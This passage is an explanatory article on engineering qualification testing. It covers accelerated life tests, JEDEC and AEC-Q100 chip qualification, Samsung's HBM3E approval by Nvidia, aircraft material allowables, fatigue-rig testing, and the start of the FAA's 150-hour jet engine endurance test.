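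Even with the right β, the Weibull rule fails for a mechanism that has an incubation period, a time during which no unit can fail, as when moisture is still seeping through a chip's casing. If the incubation period lasts 300 hours, a 250-hour test will produce no failures from that mechanism, however many units are in it. An engineer who ran a million units for 250 hours, saw no failures and applied the rule with a β of 3 would conclude, with 90% confidence, that no more than about one in 6,800 would fail by 1,000 hours, when in fact all of them might.

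### Measuring decline instead of waiting for failure

A degradation test avoids some of this waiting because every unit yields information before it fails. Engineers define failure as a threshold, such as a certain loss of brightness or thickness. They measure each unit several times, fit a curve to its readings, and extend the curve until it crosses the threshold.

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes in which a diode counted as failed when its light fell to 60% of the initial level. Engineers tested diodes at six temperatures and two currents. None reached the threshold, so a pass-or-fail analysis would have recorded no failures. But the loss of light followed a nearly straight line when plotted against the square root of time, so the engineers extended each line to the 60% level and treated the crossing point as that diode's lifetime. They used these calculated lifetimes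 to estimate life at 20 °C and 20 milliamps.

How soon such a test can end depends partly on the measuring instrument. For a part that wears at a steady rate, engineers can predict its life from a reading at the start and another at the end of the test, each with some error:

relative error in predicted life ≈ √2 × error of one reading / wear so far

Suppose a part is allowed to lose 1 mm over ten years and the instrument is accurate to 0.001 mm. If the part wears at that rate, it loses about 0.008 mm in a month, and a wear rate estimated from that month is off by roughly 17%. After six months the error is about 3%. Measuring 100 parts for a month, instead of one part, reduces the error in their average wear rate to about 1.7%. In this case, testing more units can replace testing for longer, and so can using a better instrument. After allowing for measurement error, engineers can also use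 the readings to estimate how much the parts differ from each other, which determines when the first 1% will wear out.

But testing more units does not show whether the curve will keep its shape after the test ends. Suppose a diode loses 10% of its light in the first 1,000 hours. If the loss grows with the square root of time, it reaches 40% after 16,000 hours. If it grows steadily, it reaches 40% after 4,000. Some chemical reactions slow down as they use up their ingredients, and a diode whose light levels off at 65% of its original level would never fail by this definition. Measurements during the test can rule out some curves, but a change that begins after the last measurement would affect the predictions for every unit. Engineers can learn the shape of the curve from similar units that were run to failure, sometimes with the help of machine learning, but someone must first have run those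 units for long enough.

The method also requires a measurable quantity that declines before the part fails, so it doesn't work for a wire that snaps without warning. Some measurements destroy the unit, such as pulling a glued joint apart to find its strength. Each unit then provides only one reading, so engineers need many more units to trace the same curve.

### One failure in a billion hours

For some equipment, the required failure rate is so low that testing any practical number of units can't demonstrate it, even if the rate is constant. Aircraft designers commonly work to a limit of one failure per billion flight hours for each way a system can fail catastrophically. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from dividing an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours among about 100 such failures in a large aircraft.

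To show a failure rate of one per billion hours with 90% confidence, a maker would need 2.3 billion hours of testing without a failure. With 10,000 complete systems running day and night, that would take 26 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, and calculates that 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years to produce a single expected failure. It adds that such systems are so expensive that makers can rarely test more than ten, which raises the figure to about 114,000 years.

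Heat and voltage can speed up the ageing of a flight computer's components, but they do not expose design errors in its software any sooner. Engineers usually have little room to speed up software testing by feeding in inputs faster than in flight. Butler and Finelli point out that a flight-control system already processes ten or more inputs a second and that computers of this kind usually have little spare processing capacity. Finding and fixing errors as they appear also takes too long. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, they estimate that finding the last error that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

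Designers therefore use the system's structure and the reliability of its parts to argue that it meets such rates. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells them to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the aircraft can still fly and land safely. They usually do this with backups.

Suppose two channels can each control the aircraft, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. A maker can show that rate for one channel with 230,000 hours of testing, for example by running 100 units for 96 days. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the target.

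The pair's reliability then depends on the two channels failing independently, which testing can hardly confirm. If just one channel failure in 100 came from something that disables both channels at once, such as a shared power supply or design error, the pair would fail about once in 10 million hours. That is 100 times too often, yet a 96-day test would almost certainly not reveal it. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to using separately written programs as backups for each other, because no feasible experiment can show that they fail independently at such low rates. The current FAA guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions and data behind it.

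This approach makes some redesigns quicker to approve. If a maker changes one channel, it can keep the test results for the other and repeat only the 96 days of testing on the changed channel. If it puts the same new part in both channels, a flaw in that part could disable both, so the maker has to show from scratch that the channels fail independently.

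## What must a redesigned chip pass, and what more do carmakers demand?

A new chip spends about six to eight weeks in ovens and chambers if the maker runs all the standard tests in parallel. A redesign often takes less time, because the maker can skip tests that the change could not affect and reuse results from similar chips. Carmakers ask for larger samples and sometimes longer tests. Customers also want notice before a changed chip arrives, which can add more time than the tests.

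### The standard tests

JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018) lists each test. JEDEC reissued the standard in December 2022 and August 2025, and the 2025 edition has the same purpose. The main test times were the same in the 2009 and 2018 editions, although chips changed a great deal in between. The table gives the 2018 figures for an ordinary chip in a plastic package.

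| Test | What it looks for | Conditions | Length | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot operating life | Failures in a running chip | At least 125 °C inside the chip, highest rated voltage | 1,000 hours | 3 batches of 77 |
| Early-life failure rate | Manufacturing defects that cause failures in the first months | Same | 48 to 168 hours | 916 to show fewer than 1,000 failures per million |
| Cool operating life | Damage by fast electrons | At most 50 °C, highest rated voltage | 1,000 hours | 1 batch of 32 |
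| Hot storage | Metals mixing, oxidation and chemical decay | 150 °C, no power | 1,000 hours | 3 batches of 25 |
| Humidity with power on | Corrosion | 130 °C or 85 °C, at 85% humidity | 96 or 1,000 hours | 3 batches of 25 |
| Temperature cycling | Cracks where materials expand by different amounts | For example, −55 °C to 125 °C | 700 cycles | 3 batches of 25 |
| Static discharge and latch-up (a short circuit that a voltage spike sets off) | Electrical weakness | Set voltages and currents | No long exposure | 3 per test |

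The three batches must not be consecutive, so that the sample reflects variation in the factory's output. They must come off the line that will make the chips for sale and go through the same screening as those chips, including any burn-in. A maker therefore cannot begin formal qualification with hand-built prototypes.

If none of the 231 chips in the operating-life test fail, the result shows with 90% confidence that at most 1% would fail. Most tests of the package use only 75 chips, which can show no better than 3.1%. When JEDEC rewrote the standard after 2004, it kept 77 chips a batch for tests where scattered defects cause many of the failures, but reduced the number for many tests of wear in the materials themselves. Such wear affects every chip, so 25 chips from a batch reveal it almost as well as 77. A maker qualifying a single, unusually expensive chip may use a third of the normal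 numbers. The operating-life test then uses 77 chips, and a result with no failures shows only that at most 2.9% would fail.

The operating-life test seldom shows by itself that a chip will last. JEDEC calculates that if the activation energy is 0.4 eV instead of the usual 0.7, the test's 1,000 hours represent only 1.4 years of use. Makers therefore also test small structures on the silicon wafer for electromigration, breakdown of the insulating oxide, damage by fast electrons, gradual drift in the transistors' switching voltage, and gaps that mechanical stress opens in metal wires. JEDEC expects this evidence when a maker introduces a new manufacturing process or a relevant new material, but does not require new tests for each chip. Hundreds of designs can share one set of results, so a redesign that stays on the same process avoids what may be its longest wait.

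For temperature cycling, JEDEC lets the maker choose among several temperature ranges and adjusts the number of cycles so that each range does about the same damage to solder. It uses the Coffin-Manson formula with an exponent of 2, which makes 500 swings of 215 °C, 700 swings of 180 °C and 2,300 swings of 100 °C roughly equal. In JEDEC's example, a desktop computer goes through 2,000 swings of 40 °C in five years. By the same formula, the 700 test swings are equivalent to 14,175 swings of 40 °C, about seven times the computer's five-year total.

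### Adding up the calendar

Most of these tests can run at the same time on different chips, but some have to follow others. Before the humidity tests and temperature cycling, chips go through preconditioning, which imitates damp storage and soldering to a circuit board. Diodes Incorporated's *Change in passivation material from Intervia 8023 to HD 4110* (2026), an American chip maker's notice to its customers, describes a typical eight-day sequence. The chips bake for 24 hours at 125 °C, spend 168 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity, and then pass three times through a soldering oven at 260 °C.

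Memory chips that keep their data without power go through a longer sequence of tests. Rewriting wears out the cells, and worn cells may lose data sooner, so engineers rewrite them repeatedly before testing how long they hold data. The rewriting takes up to 500 hours. Engineers then bake one group of chips for either 1,000 hours at 100 °C or 100 hours at 125 °C, both of which JEDEC accepts. Another group, rewritten at room temperature, spends 500 more hours at room temperature, because heat does not speed up some kinds of data loss and may even reverse them.

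| Sequence | Hours | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hot or cool operating life | 1,000 | 42 |
| Preconditioning, then humidity at 130 °C | 192 + 96 | 12 |
| Preconditioning, then 700 temperature cycles at two an hour | 192 + 350 | 23 |
| Preconditioning, then hot storage | 192 + 1,000 | 50 |
| Memory: rewriting, then 100 °C | 500 + 1,000 | 63 |
| Memory: rewriting, then 125 °C | 500 + 100 | 25 |
| Memory: rewriting, then room temperature | 500 + 500 | 42 |

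An ordinary chip therefore needs about 50 days of testing, or 42 if its maker skips the damp soak before hot storage, which JEDEC makes optional. Running the tests one after another, with a 48-hour early-life test, would take 3,686 hours, or 154 days. Running them in parallel, with more ovens, chambers and chips, saves about 100 of those days but can't remove the other 50. Apart from the early-life test, the standard list uses up only about 500 chips.

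A milder temperature range can lengthen the test. JEDEC warns that the widest ranges may not suit chips mounted face down on a plastic base, as large processors usually are. If the maker uses the mildest range, 0 °C to 100 °C, 2,300 cycles at two an hour take 48 days, and preconditioning brings the total to 56. Heating and cooling the chamber faster would shorten this, and milder swings make that easier because they need less heating.

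These totals assume that nothing fails. If a chip fails at the last reading, at 1,000 hours, engineers may have to find the cause, correct it and start again. JEDEC lets them discount a failure that had nothing to do with the test, such as damage in handling. A maker that tests more chips can also accept a few failures, since JEDEC treats three among 668 as equivalent to none among 230. When a changed chip fails requalification, the maker can still get approval by finding the cause and showing that the correction works. It can even qualify and ship the part before the correction is in place if it shows that it has contained the problem, so that bad chips don't reach customers.

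### What a redesign has to repeat

JEDEC groups chips into qualification families when they share a manufacturing process and design rules and have similar circuits. It also groups packages that share a construction and differ only in size and number of connections. A redesigned chip from a family that has already qualified needs samples from only one batch instead of three. This cuts the operating-life sample from 231 chips to 77, but each still runs for 1,000 hours. To save time as well, the maker has to leave out whole tests.

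Results from other chips in the same family can replace new test results if the combined sample gives the same 90% confidence. The maker must still test the specific chip for resistance to static discharge and latch-up, and check its electrical behaviour. These tests are quick, so a redesigned chip that needs no others can qualify within days of leaving the factory.

The other way is to leave out tests whose results the change could not affect. JEDEC lists 27 tests and, for each kind of change, marks some as recommended and others as worth considering.

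| Change | Tests recommended | Tests to consider |
|---|---|---|
| New package for a qualified chip | 11 | 5 |
| Same circuit made 5% to 20% smaller | 10 | 4 |
| Larger or smaller silicon wafers | 7 | 6 |
| New assembly site | 6 | 6 |
| New wafer factory | 3 | 2 |
| New moulding plastic | 3 | 1 |
| New protective coating on the chip | 1 | 5 |
| New plating on the metal frame | 1 | 1 |

A reduction of more than 20% in the smallest features counts as a new process, but a maker that adds a machine of a type it has already qualified only has to show that the machine works within the same limits. A minor change to a chip's logic may need only a check that the logic works. Moving production to a site that has already qualified for the same process also needs no new life tests, unless the site has been idle for more than three years.

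One change can affect hundreds of products, and testing each would be slow and expensive. Under JEDEC's procedure, the maker first lists the ways the change could make each product fail. It then tests one batch of each of the three products it expects to be most sensitive. If those pass, the rest also qualify.

All of this depends on knowing what the change could affect. A new moulding plastic, for instance, may squeeze the silicon inside it differently, so JEDEC tells makers to assess how a change interacts with the parts that stay the same. It also tells them not to rely on the standard tests where they suspect a new failure mechanism. They must first study how that mechanism responds to stress, which again requires slow experiments in cooler ovens. The shortcuts are therefore most useful for redesigns that resemble what the maker already sells.

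### A new coating for six car chips

The Diodes notice, for example, covers six analog automotive chips that share two silicon designs. Diodes planned to replace an epoxy in the passivation, the layer that protects a chip's surface, with a polyimide, another kind of plastic. For such a change, JEDEC's list marks one test as recommended and five as worth considering.

Diodes cites a much longer list of results, and those for the two changed designs all come from what the industry calls qualification by similarity. Some are from tests of a smaller chip made in the same factory on the same process, with the same kind of copper bonding wire and moulding plastic. Others are from tests of three earlier batches of each of the two designs. If the test plans' reference numbers are dates, as they appear to be, the borrowed results go back to 2019 and 2020.

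In the borrowed tests, the smaller chip went through 1,000 temperature cycles from −65 °C to 150 °C, 192 hours of humidity at 130 °C, 1,000 hours of operation and 2,000 hours of storage at 150 °C. Borrowing the results saved about twelve weeks, the length of the storage test. The argument for borrowing them is weaker for one of the changed designs, which has more than twice the area of the smaller chip, because a larger chip is generally under more stress as its package heats and cools. The earlier batches cover that size, but the certificate gives only the thickness of their passivation, not its material. A careful customer would ask which results came from chips coated with the new polyimide.

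| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | An engineer submits the qualification report |
| 30 September 2025 | Diodes approves it |
| 27 May 2026 | Diodes notifies customers |
| 26 June 2026 | Last day for customers to object or ask for samples |
| 25 August 2026 | Earliest date for the change |

The change could take effect 329 days after Diodes approved the tests. The notice period for customers took up 90 of those days. Diodes did not explain the other 239 in its notice, but they may have been spent preparing production or using up stock. None of the 329 days was stress time, and a faster oven would not have brought the new coating to customers any sooner.

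### What carmakers add

JEDEC cautions that its tests may not suit chips under a car's bonnet. Carmakers rely on AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council, which three large carmakers set up to agree on common rules for parts, according to Renesas' *AEC-Q100 Qualification*. The standard applies to new chips and to major changes to existing ones.

The standard grades chips by the highest surrounding temperature they must work in. The upper limit is 150 °C for grade 0, 125 °C for grade 1, 105 °C for grade 2 and 85 °C for grade 3, and the lower limit is −40 °C for all four. The storage times below, and the cycles for grades 2 and 3, come from ASM International's comparison of the package tests for the different grades with JEDEC's.

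| Grade | Temperature cycles | Hot storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 from −55 °C to 150 °C | 1,000 hours at 175 °C or 2,000 hours at 150 °C |
| 1 | 1,000 from −55 °C to 150 °C, or 500 from −65 °C | 1,000 hours at 150 °C or 500 hours at 175 °C |
| 2 | 1,000 from −55 °C to 125 °C | 1,000 hours at 125 °C or 500 hours at 150 °C |
| 3 | 500 from −55 °C to 125 °C | Same as grade 2 |

A hotter oven halves the storage time in every grade. A grade 0 chip needs 83 days at 150 °C, or 42 if its maker can use 175 °C. There is little room to raise the temperature further, because JEDEC warns that heat above 180 °C can suppress the stress damage in metal wires that the test should reveal. Very high temperatures can also open voids where two metals meet, and these voids would not form in service.

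The operating-life test has a similar option. Diodes accepts 408 hours at 150 °C in place of 1,000 hours at 125 °C, which saves 25 days. This is 108 hours longer than the Texas Instruments test at the same temperature, so it is still equivalent to the full 1,000 hours for failure mechanisms that respond less strongly to heat, with an activation energy of about 0.52 eV instead of 0.7 eV.

Makers that follow AEC-Q100 also test larger samples, usually putting 77 chips from each of three batches through the package tests, where JEDEC asks for 25. According to Texas Instruments' *Qualification summary FAQs*, they also measure the chips' electrical behaviour at both room and high temperature, before and after the stress. Testing at high temperature can reveal faults that don't appear at room temperature.

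To catch early failures, makers run 800 chips from each of three batches for 48 hours at 125 °C. At an acceleration factor of 78, this represents about five months of continuous use at 55 °C. If all 2,400 chips survive, the maker can be 90% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of chips would fail this way. That is far from enough for a carmaker, because in a car with 1,000 chips, each with a 0.1% chance of failing early, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a maker would have to test 2.3 million chips without a failure. Chip makers therefore add screening in production, for example by rejecting chips whose measurements meet the specification but are far from the batch average.

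Qualcomm's *Part reliability* lists a recent chip's test results under AEC-Q100's headings. Samsung makes the silicon on a 4-nanometre process, and two other companies, in South Korea and Taiwan, assemble the packages. Qualcomm ran the operating-life test on 231 chips and the early-life test on 2,400, but repeated the main package tests in full for each assembler. Together these tests took about 4,500 chips if none was used twice, and none failed. Testing the second assembler's packages took about 900 more chips but no extra time, because both sets could run at once. For wear-out of the transistors and wiring, Qualcomm lists only a pass for each mechanism. For errors caused by stray radiation, it relies on the factory's simulations.

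The longest exposure on Qualcomm's list is 1,000 hours, the same as in JEDEC's 2009 edition, so making transistors smaller has not shortened it.

Other changes in the car industry have taken longer. When the American chip maker onsemi altered the metal frame inside one of its regulators and the features that grip the moulding plastic, it stored 231 chips at 150 °C for 2,016 hours, or twelve weeks. But onsemi's *Final Product/Process Change Notification* (2024) reports testing only 77 chips of one product in each long test, a third of the full 231, for at most 1,008 hours. Even within one company, the time depends on what the maker changes and what evidence it already has.

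Either time may be too short for a demanding position in a car. *Robustness Validation Semiconductor* (2015), published by the German electrical industry association ZVEI, explains that an annex to AEC-Q100 helps engineers choose between the standard durations, longer ones and robustness validation. Robustness validation means finding out how much stress a chip survives before it fails, and comparing this with the stress it will meet in a particular car. It requires more knowledge of the failure mechanisms than a pass-or-fail test does, and may take longer because engineers have to wait for failures. The chip that spends 12,000 hours at 87 °C is a simple case for a longer test, because it needs 1,393 hours in a 125 °C oven, more than two weeks beyond the standard 1,000 hours.

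### Approving the production line and announcing changes

Passing AEC-Q100 shows that a chip design can survive. Carmakers also want evidence that the factory can make it consistently, which they get through the production part approval process (PPAP). The Automotive Industry Action Group, a North American trade body, publishes the PPAP manual. By default, the supplier makes at least 300 consecutive parts in a run of one to eight hours, on the real production line with the normal staff and tools. It submits measurements of these parts, test results, an analysis of what could go wrong, a process control plan and a signed warrant. The customer then approves the part, grants temporary approval or rejects it.

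Measurements count as good enough if the average lies far from the limits, compared with the normal spread. The usual index is:

Ppk = smaller of (mean − lower limit) / 3σ and (upper limit − mean) / 3σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurements. Carmakers generally look for a value of about 1.67, and JEDEC asks for 1.66 in tests of how firmly a chip's wires are attached. At this value the nearest limit is five standard deviations from the average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, fewer than one part in a million falls beyond that limit.

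PPAP adds little physical waiting, since a production run takes a day at most. However, the file must include the life-test results, so the supplier can prepare everything else early but cannot complete it until the oven tests finish. How long the customer's review then takes depends on people, and both sides could do much of that work in advance.

After approval, the supplier cannot change the part without telling customers. The Diodes notice gave customers 30 days to object, after which Diodes would treat silence as consent. Diodes promised to wait 90 days before making the change unless a customer agreed in writing to an earlier date. Customers who had negotiated their own terms would deal with Diodes separately.

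The 90 days are barely enough for a customer to repeat the tests. A customer who asks for samples on day 30 has 60 days left, and a 1,000-hour test takes 42 of them, which leaves Diodes 18 days to supply the samples. A 2,000-hour test would take longer than the 60 days. Customers therefore rely largely on the supplier's data.

Delays can add up along the supply chain. A chip maker usually sells to a company that builds a module, such as an engine controller, and that company sells to the carmaker. If the module maker takes 90 days to accept the new chip and only then gives the carmaker 90 days' notice, the change takes at least 180 days. If both companies heard at once and shared the test results, 90 days could be enough. The companies could shorten these periods by agreement, unlike the hours of oven testing.

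### Samsung's nineteen months

Large customers may also run their own tests, and a chip can fail these after passing everyone else's. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processors that train and run AI models. Samsung developed a version called HBM3E with twelve layers in February 2024. In September 2025 the South Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily reported that this memory had passed Nvidia's tests, in *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months*. Samsung would not confirm the report.

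Stress testing can account for only part of those 19 months (about 580 days). Nvidia does not publish its tests, but if they take as long as JEDEC's, one round lasts about 50 days, or 9% of the total. Samsung failed repeatedly, according to The Asia Business Daily. After each failure it had to find the cause, change the design or the process, make new memory and try again.

Each failed attempt adds another round of repair, manufacturing and testing. Suppose, for illustration, that making and stacking new samples takes 90 days, testing takes 50, and finding and correcting a fault takes 60. A memory that passed at the first attempt would qualify in 140 days. One failure would bring the total to 340 days, and two failures to 540, which is close to Samsung's 19 months. Testing accounts for 150 of the 540 days and manufacturing for 270. Even if engineers could find and correct each fault instantly,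 the three attempts would still take 420 days. Stress testing probably took up a smaller share of Samsung's time than this example suggests, because a memory that runs too hot or too slowly fails on the first day and never reaches the long tests.

During the same period, Samsung was selling HBM3E to other chip designers, AMD and Broadcom. So whether a part qualifies depends partly on the customer. JEDEC allows for this by letting the supplier and buyer agree on sample sizes and defect rates. Buyers run different risks and build different machines, and a memory that satisfies one processor may not meet another's speed or temperature limits.

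Nvidia releases new versions of these processors, called accelerators, roughly once a year. In the model above, a memory maker that begins building samples a year before a launch has time for one failure but not two. Samsung's 19 months were longer than the gap between launches, and it became the third supplier, after SK Hynix and Micron, with small volumes at first. SK Hynix was supplying 75% of Nvidia's HBM3E at the time, and attention was already turning to HBM4, the next generation. An industry official told the newspaper that Nvidia would not want to depend on a single supplier, and that Samsung's progress with HBM3E might help it with HBM4.

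Yearly releases are possible because the generations overlap. One team tests this year's memory while another designs next year's, so a long qualification delays each generation without reducing the number that come out. But designers must settle much of the new generation before the previous one has finished its tests, let alone spent a year in service. If launches are 12 months apart and qualification takes 19 months, a fault found in the last round of tests comes too late to guide the next generation's design, which may already contain the same fault.

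## What must a new aircraft material, structure or engine pass?

Aircraft are too expensive to test by the hundred, as chips are, so manufacturers test thousands of small pieces of material, then a smaller number of larger parts, and finally one whole airframe, which may spend years on a rig. Engines go through separate tests. US rules allow a new aircraft to enter service while its longest test is still running.

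### From small samples to a whole airframe

Boeing calls this sequence its building-block approach. According to Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026), engineers start by stressing thousands of small material samples, called coupons, in extreme conditions, then move on to parts and assemblies. Boeing's *787 Quality Information* reports more than 100,000 small-scale tests for the 787, as well as tests of major fuselage sections and the outer wing.

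| Level | Typical specimen | What engineers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon | A strip of material, pulled until it breaks | How strong the material is, and how much its strength varies |
| Element | A bolted joint, or a panel with a stiffener | How far holes, fasteners and edges weaken it |
| Component | A tailplane or a section of fuselage | How loads pass from one part to another |
| Airframe | A complete structure without cabin or systems | How the large assemblies behave when joined |

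Makers run the cheap tests first because a fault costs more to correct once they have built large parts. But some faults appear only near the top of the pyramid. Aerospace Testing International (2015) reports that Boeing started the 787's fatigue test 18 months late because of a design flaw where the wing joins the body. Coupon tests are unlikely to reveal such a flaw because it depends on how large parts share a load.

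A redesign does not always have to start with coupon tests. A new bracket in a familiar aluminium alloy may need only element tests and analysis. But a new resin for a carbon-fibre wing changes the strength of the material itself, so its maker has to begin with coupons and then find out which larger tests to repeat.

### How strong is the material?

Aircraft designers use a material allowable, a strength that a stated share of the material will exceed, with stated confidence. They don't use the average strength because half of what they buy would be weaker. At least 90% of the material exceeds a B-basis value, with 95% confidence. For an A-basis value the share is 99%, with the same confidence. US rules require A-basis strength where the failure of a single member would destroy the structure, and accept B-basis strength where other members could take over the load.

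If strengths follow a normal distribution, engineers calculate the allowable from the sample:

allowable = mean − k × standard deviation

The factor *k* shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a material has a mean strength of 1,000 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 60 MPa. Testing 18 specimens gives a *k* of 1.97 and a B-basis value of 882 MPa. Testing 30 raises the B-basis value to 893 MPa, and an unlimited number would raise it to 923 MPa. An A-basis value from 100 specimens would be 839 MPa. Extra specimens therefore let designers make parts slightly lighter, but going from 18 to 30 raises the B-basis value by only about 1%.

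A maker that does not know how a material's strength is distributed can use the strength of the weakest specimen as the limit. This takes 29 specimens for a B-basis value and 299 for an A-basis value, according to the zero-failure formula.

Two handbooks set the usual sample sizes, CMH-17 for composites such as carbon fibre in resin, and MMPDS for metals.

| Allowable | Handbook | Batches | Specimens |
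|---|---|---|---|
| B-basis, reduced sample | CMH-17 | 3 | 18 |
| B-basis, full sample | CMH-17 | 5 | 30 |
| A-basis, reduced sample | CMH-17 | 5 | 55 |
| A-basis, full sample | CMH-17 | 10 | 75 |
| A-basis, known distribution | MMPDS | 10 | 100 |
| A-basis, unknown distribution | MMPDS | 10 | 299 |

These numbers apply to each property in each condition. A maker that needs 20 properties of a composite in three conditions (cold, room temperature, and hot and damp) would test 1,080 specimens even with the smallest B-basis sample.

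Pulling a test coupon apart takes minutes, and more test machines can shorten that part of the work. Making several separate batches takes much longer, as does exposing specimens to moisture, which weakens the resin. A laminate 2 mm thick can take a month or more to absorb all the water it will hold, even in a warm, humid chamber. The time grows with the square of the thickness, so a 4 mm laminate takes about four times as long.

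Ng and Tomblin (2017), who wrote NCAMP's operating procedures, expect a maker to finish its research and factory trials before qualification begins. For a new material, this work usually includes making panels about three feet by four with the awkward features of real parts, such as curves and changes in thickness, and cutting them up to look for voids. The White House paper that launched the Materials Genome Initiative in 2011 put the typical time from first research to first use of a new class of material, including qualification, at 10 to 20 years.

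### Sharing the results

Aircraft companies used to keep their test data to themselves, so several would qualify the same material separately. In 1995 NASA began a programme to share the data, and in 2005 it set up NCAMP at Wichita State University to extend the programme to the whole aerospace industry. European and US regulators accept data from NCAMP's process, according to AviationPros' *European Aviation Safety Agency Announces Acceptance of NCAMP Material Certification Process*.

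A company that wants to use a material from the database makes panels from one batch, or sometimes two, and shows statistically that they match those from the original three or five batches. Ng and Tomblin estimate that this costs about 10% to 15% as much as a full qualification. The company can also start preliminary design sooner, because it can use the published values.

The comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good material on each property. With 30 independent properties, the chance of at least one wrong rejection would be 79%. NCAMP allows one retest of each property, which lowers that chance to about 7%.

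Ng and Tomblin warn that this shortcut covers only minor changes. A composite's properties depend heavily on how the factory cures it, and some composites that cure without a pressure vessel may come out differently in Denver, where the air is thinner, than at sea level. In most cases designers also have to adjust the published allowables for the layers, temperatures and moisture of the actual part, which often takes more tests.

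Much of the remaining time goes to steps that must happen in order. The participants approve a test plan and two specifications before anyone makes a panel. An inspector then checks the panels, technicians scan them with ultrasound, and a laboratory cuts them into specimens. An independent engineer witnesses some of the tests, and NCAMP calculates the allowables. Finally, the companies audit the supplier again. Better planning and more staff could shorten nearly all of these steps.

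### One airframe, 165,000 flights

An airliner's body stretches slightly each time the crew pressurises the cabin, and its wings bend in flight. Over thousands of flights, these loads make cracks grow. On a fatigue rig, hydraulic jacks apply the same loads to a real airframe, one simulated flight after another.

Boeing tested the 787 this way from August 2010 to September 2015. It simulated 165,000 flights, about 3.75 times the design life of 44,000, and reports no fatigue in the composite airframe. An aircraft making the fleet's average of 600 flights a year would take 275 years to fly that many.

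Engineers achieve this compression mainly by leaving out the uneventful parts of a flight. When Boeing tested the first 777, each simulated 90-minute flight took about four minutes, according to Boeing (1997). Engineers also usually leave out loads too small to cause damage, according to *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), from the US regulator, the FAA. They also trim the rare, very large loads, which can bias the result.

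| Aircraft | Simulated flights | Design life in flights | Test period | Flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 777 | 120,000 | 60,000 | January 1995 to March 1997 | About 250 when running |
| 787 | 165,000 | 44,000 | August 2010 to September 2015 | About 90 on average |
| 777-9 | 63,000 of 120,000 by July 2026 | Less than 40,000 | Still running | About 160 |

The 777 rig could have finished its test in 16 months at 250 simulated flights a day, but the test took 26 months. Boeing stopped the rig for inspections every other weekend, which explains only part of the difference. The 777-9 test has about 57,000 simulated flights left, which would take roughly another year at its present rate.

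The number of design lives in a test depends on which design life the maker uses. In 1997 Boeing counted the 120,000 flights in the 777's test as two lifetimes, but it now counts them as three in *777 Quality Information*.

### Why one airframe has to outlast several lifetimes

Testing one airframe shows little about how much airframes vary, so the FAA treats the tested airframe's life as the fleet average and divides it by a safety factor. It recommends testing for at least twice the limit of validity, the number of flights or hours beyond which no aircraft of that model may operate. Widespread fatigue damage consists of many cracks, each too small for inspectors to find reliably, that together weaken the structure. If the structure lasts three times the limit without such damage, the maker can avoid mandatory repairs or replacements to address it.

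The Weibull rule for trading units against time gives a sense of how much reliability these factors demonstrate. With a β of 5, typical of fatigue in aerospace parts, one airframe that survives two lifetimes of testing gives 90% confidence that at least 93% of airframes would survive one. Three lifetimes raise that figure to 99%, and the 787's 3.75 lifetimes raise it to 99.7%. A lower β would reduce all three figures.

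After the flights end, engineers still have to look for hidden cracks. They can load the airframe heavily to prove it has kept its strength, or take it apart and examine it. The FAA notes that a thorough teardown takes significant resources and usually destroys the test airframe.

The rig also speeds up only some kinds of ageing. Metal that spends five years on a rig has about five years to corrode, however many flights the jacks simulate. For corrosion and accidental damage, the FAA relies mainly on comparison with maintenance that has worked on earlier aircraft, so inspectors look for both throughout the aircraft's service.

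### Flying before the test ends

According to Boeing's *15 years on, the 787 Dreamliner continues to lead* (2026), the FAA certified the 787 on 26 August 2011. That was about a year into the five-year test. All Nippon Airways began passenger flights that October.

Under the FAA's guidance, a maker can get its certificate before finishing the test if the regulator has approved a plan for completing it. Until the test is finished, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has undergone in simulation. By certification, the maker should have tested enough to cover at least a year of service. An aircraft that makes 1,500 flights a year would need 3,000 simulated flights, which take 19 days on a rig running 160 a day.

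The rig simulates flights much faster than any aircraft in service makes them. If the 787 rig had run at its average pace from the start, it would have completed about 32,000 simulated flights by certification, enough to allow each aircraft about 16,000. The busiest 787 had made about 16,500 flights by April 2024, more than 12 years later. The fatigue test did not delay the 787's entry into service, but the flaw at the wing joint delayed the start of the test.

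Under this arrangement, the rig may expose a fault when airlines already own hundreds of aircraft with the same weakness. The maker then has to inspect and modify them, as well as change the production line.

A maker that changes an aircraft it has already tested can often reuse the evidence. Boeing used the first 777's test results to design a heavier version and the longer 777-300. The FAA's default for a new version is another test of the whole airframe, but existing data may limit the test to the parts that changed. The maker has to account for any differences in materials, dimensions, assembly, weight and cabin pressure. For smaller changes, it can sometimes rely on analysis that agrees with an earlier full-scale test.

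Testing can also take less time if a new part will be fitted only to older aircraft. Suppose a model has a limit of 44,000 flights, and the part could develop widespread cracking. To show that the part will last from the aircraft's first flight to the limit, the maker would simulate 132,000 flights, which takes about 27 months at 160 a day. On aircraft that have already used 75% of their limit, the part has to last only 11,000 more flights. The FAA recommends testing it for three times that, or 33,000 flights, which takes about seven months.

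### The 150-hour engine test

The *Endurance test* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a new jet engine to run for at least 150 hours on a test stand. For an ordinary airliner engine, the test consists of 25 six-hour runs.

| Part of each six-hour run | Time |
|---|---|
| Switching between takeoff power and idle every five minutes | 1 hour |
| Maximum continuous power in 15 runs, takeoff power in the other 10 | 30 minutes |
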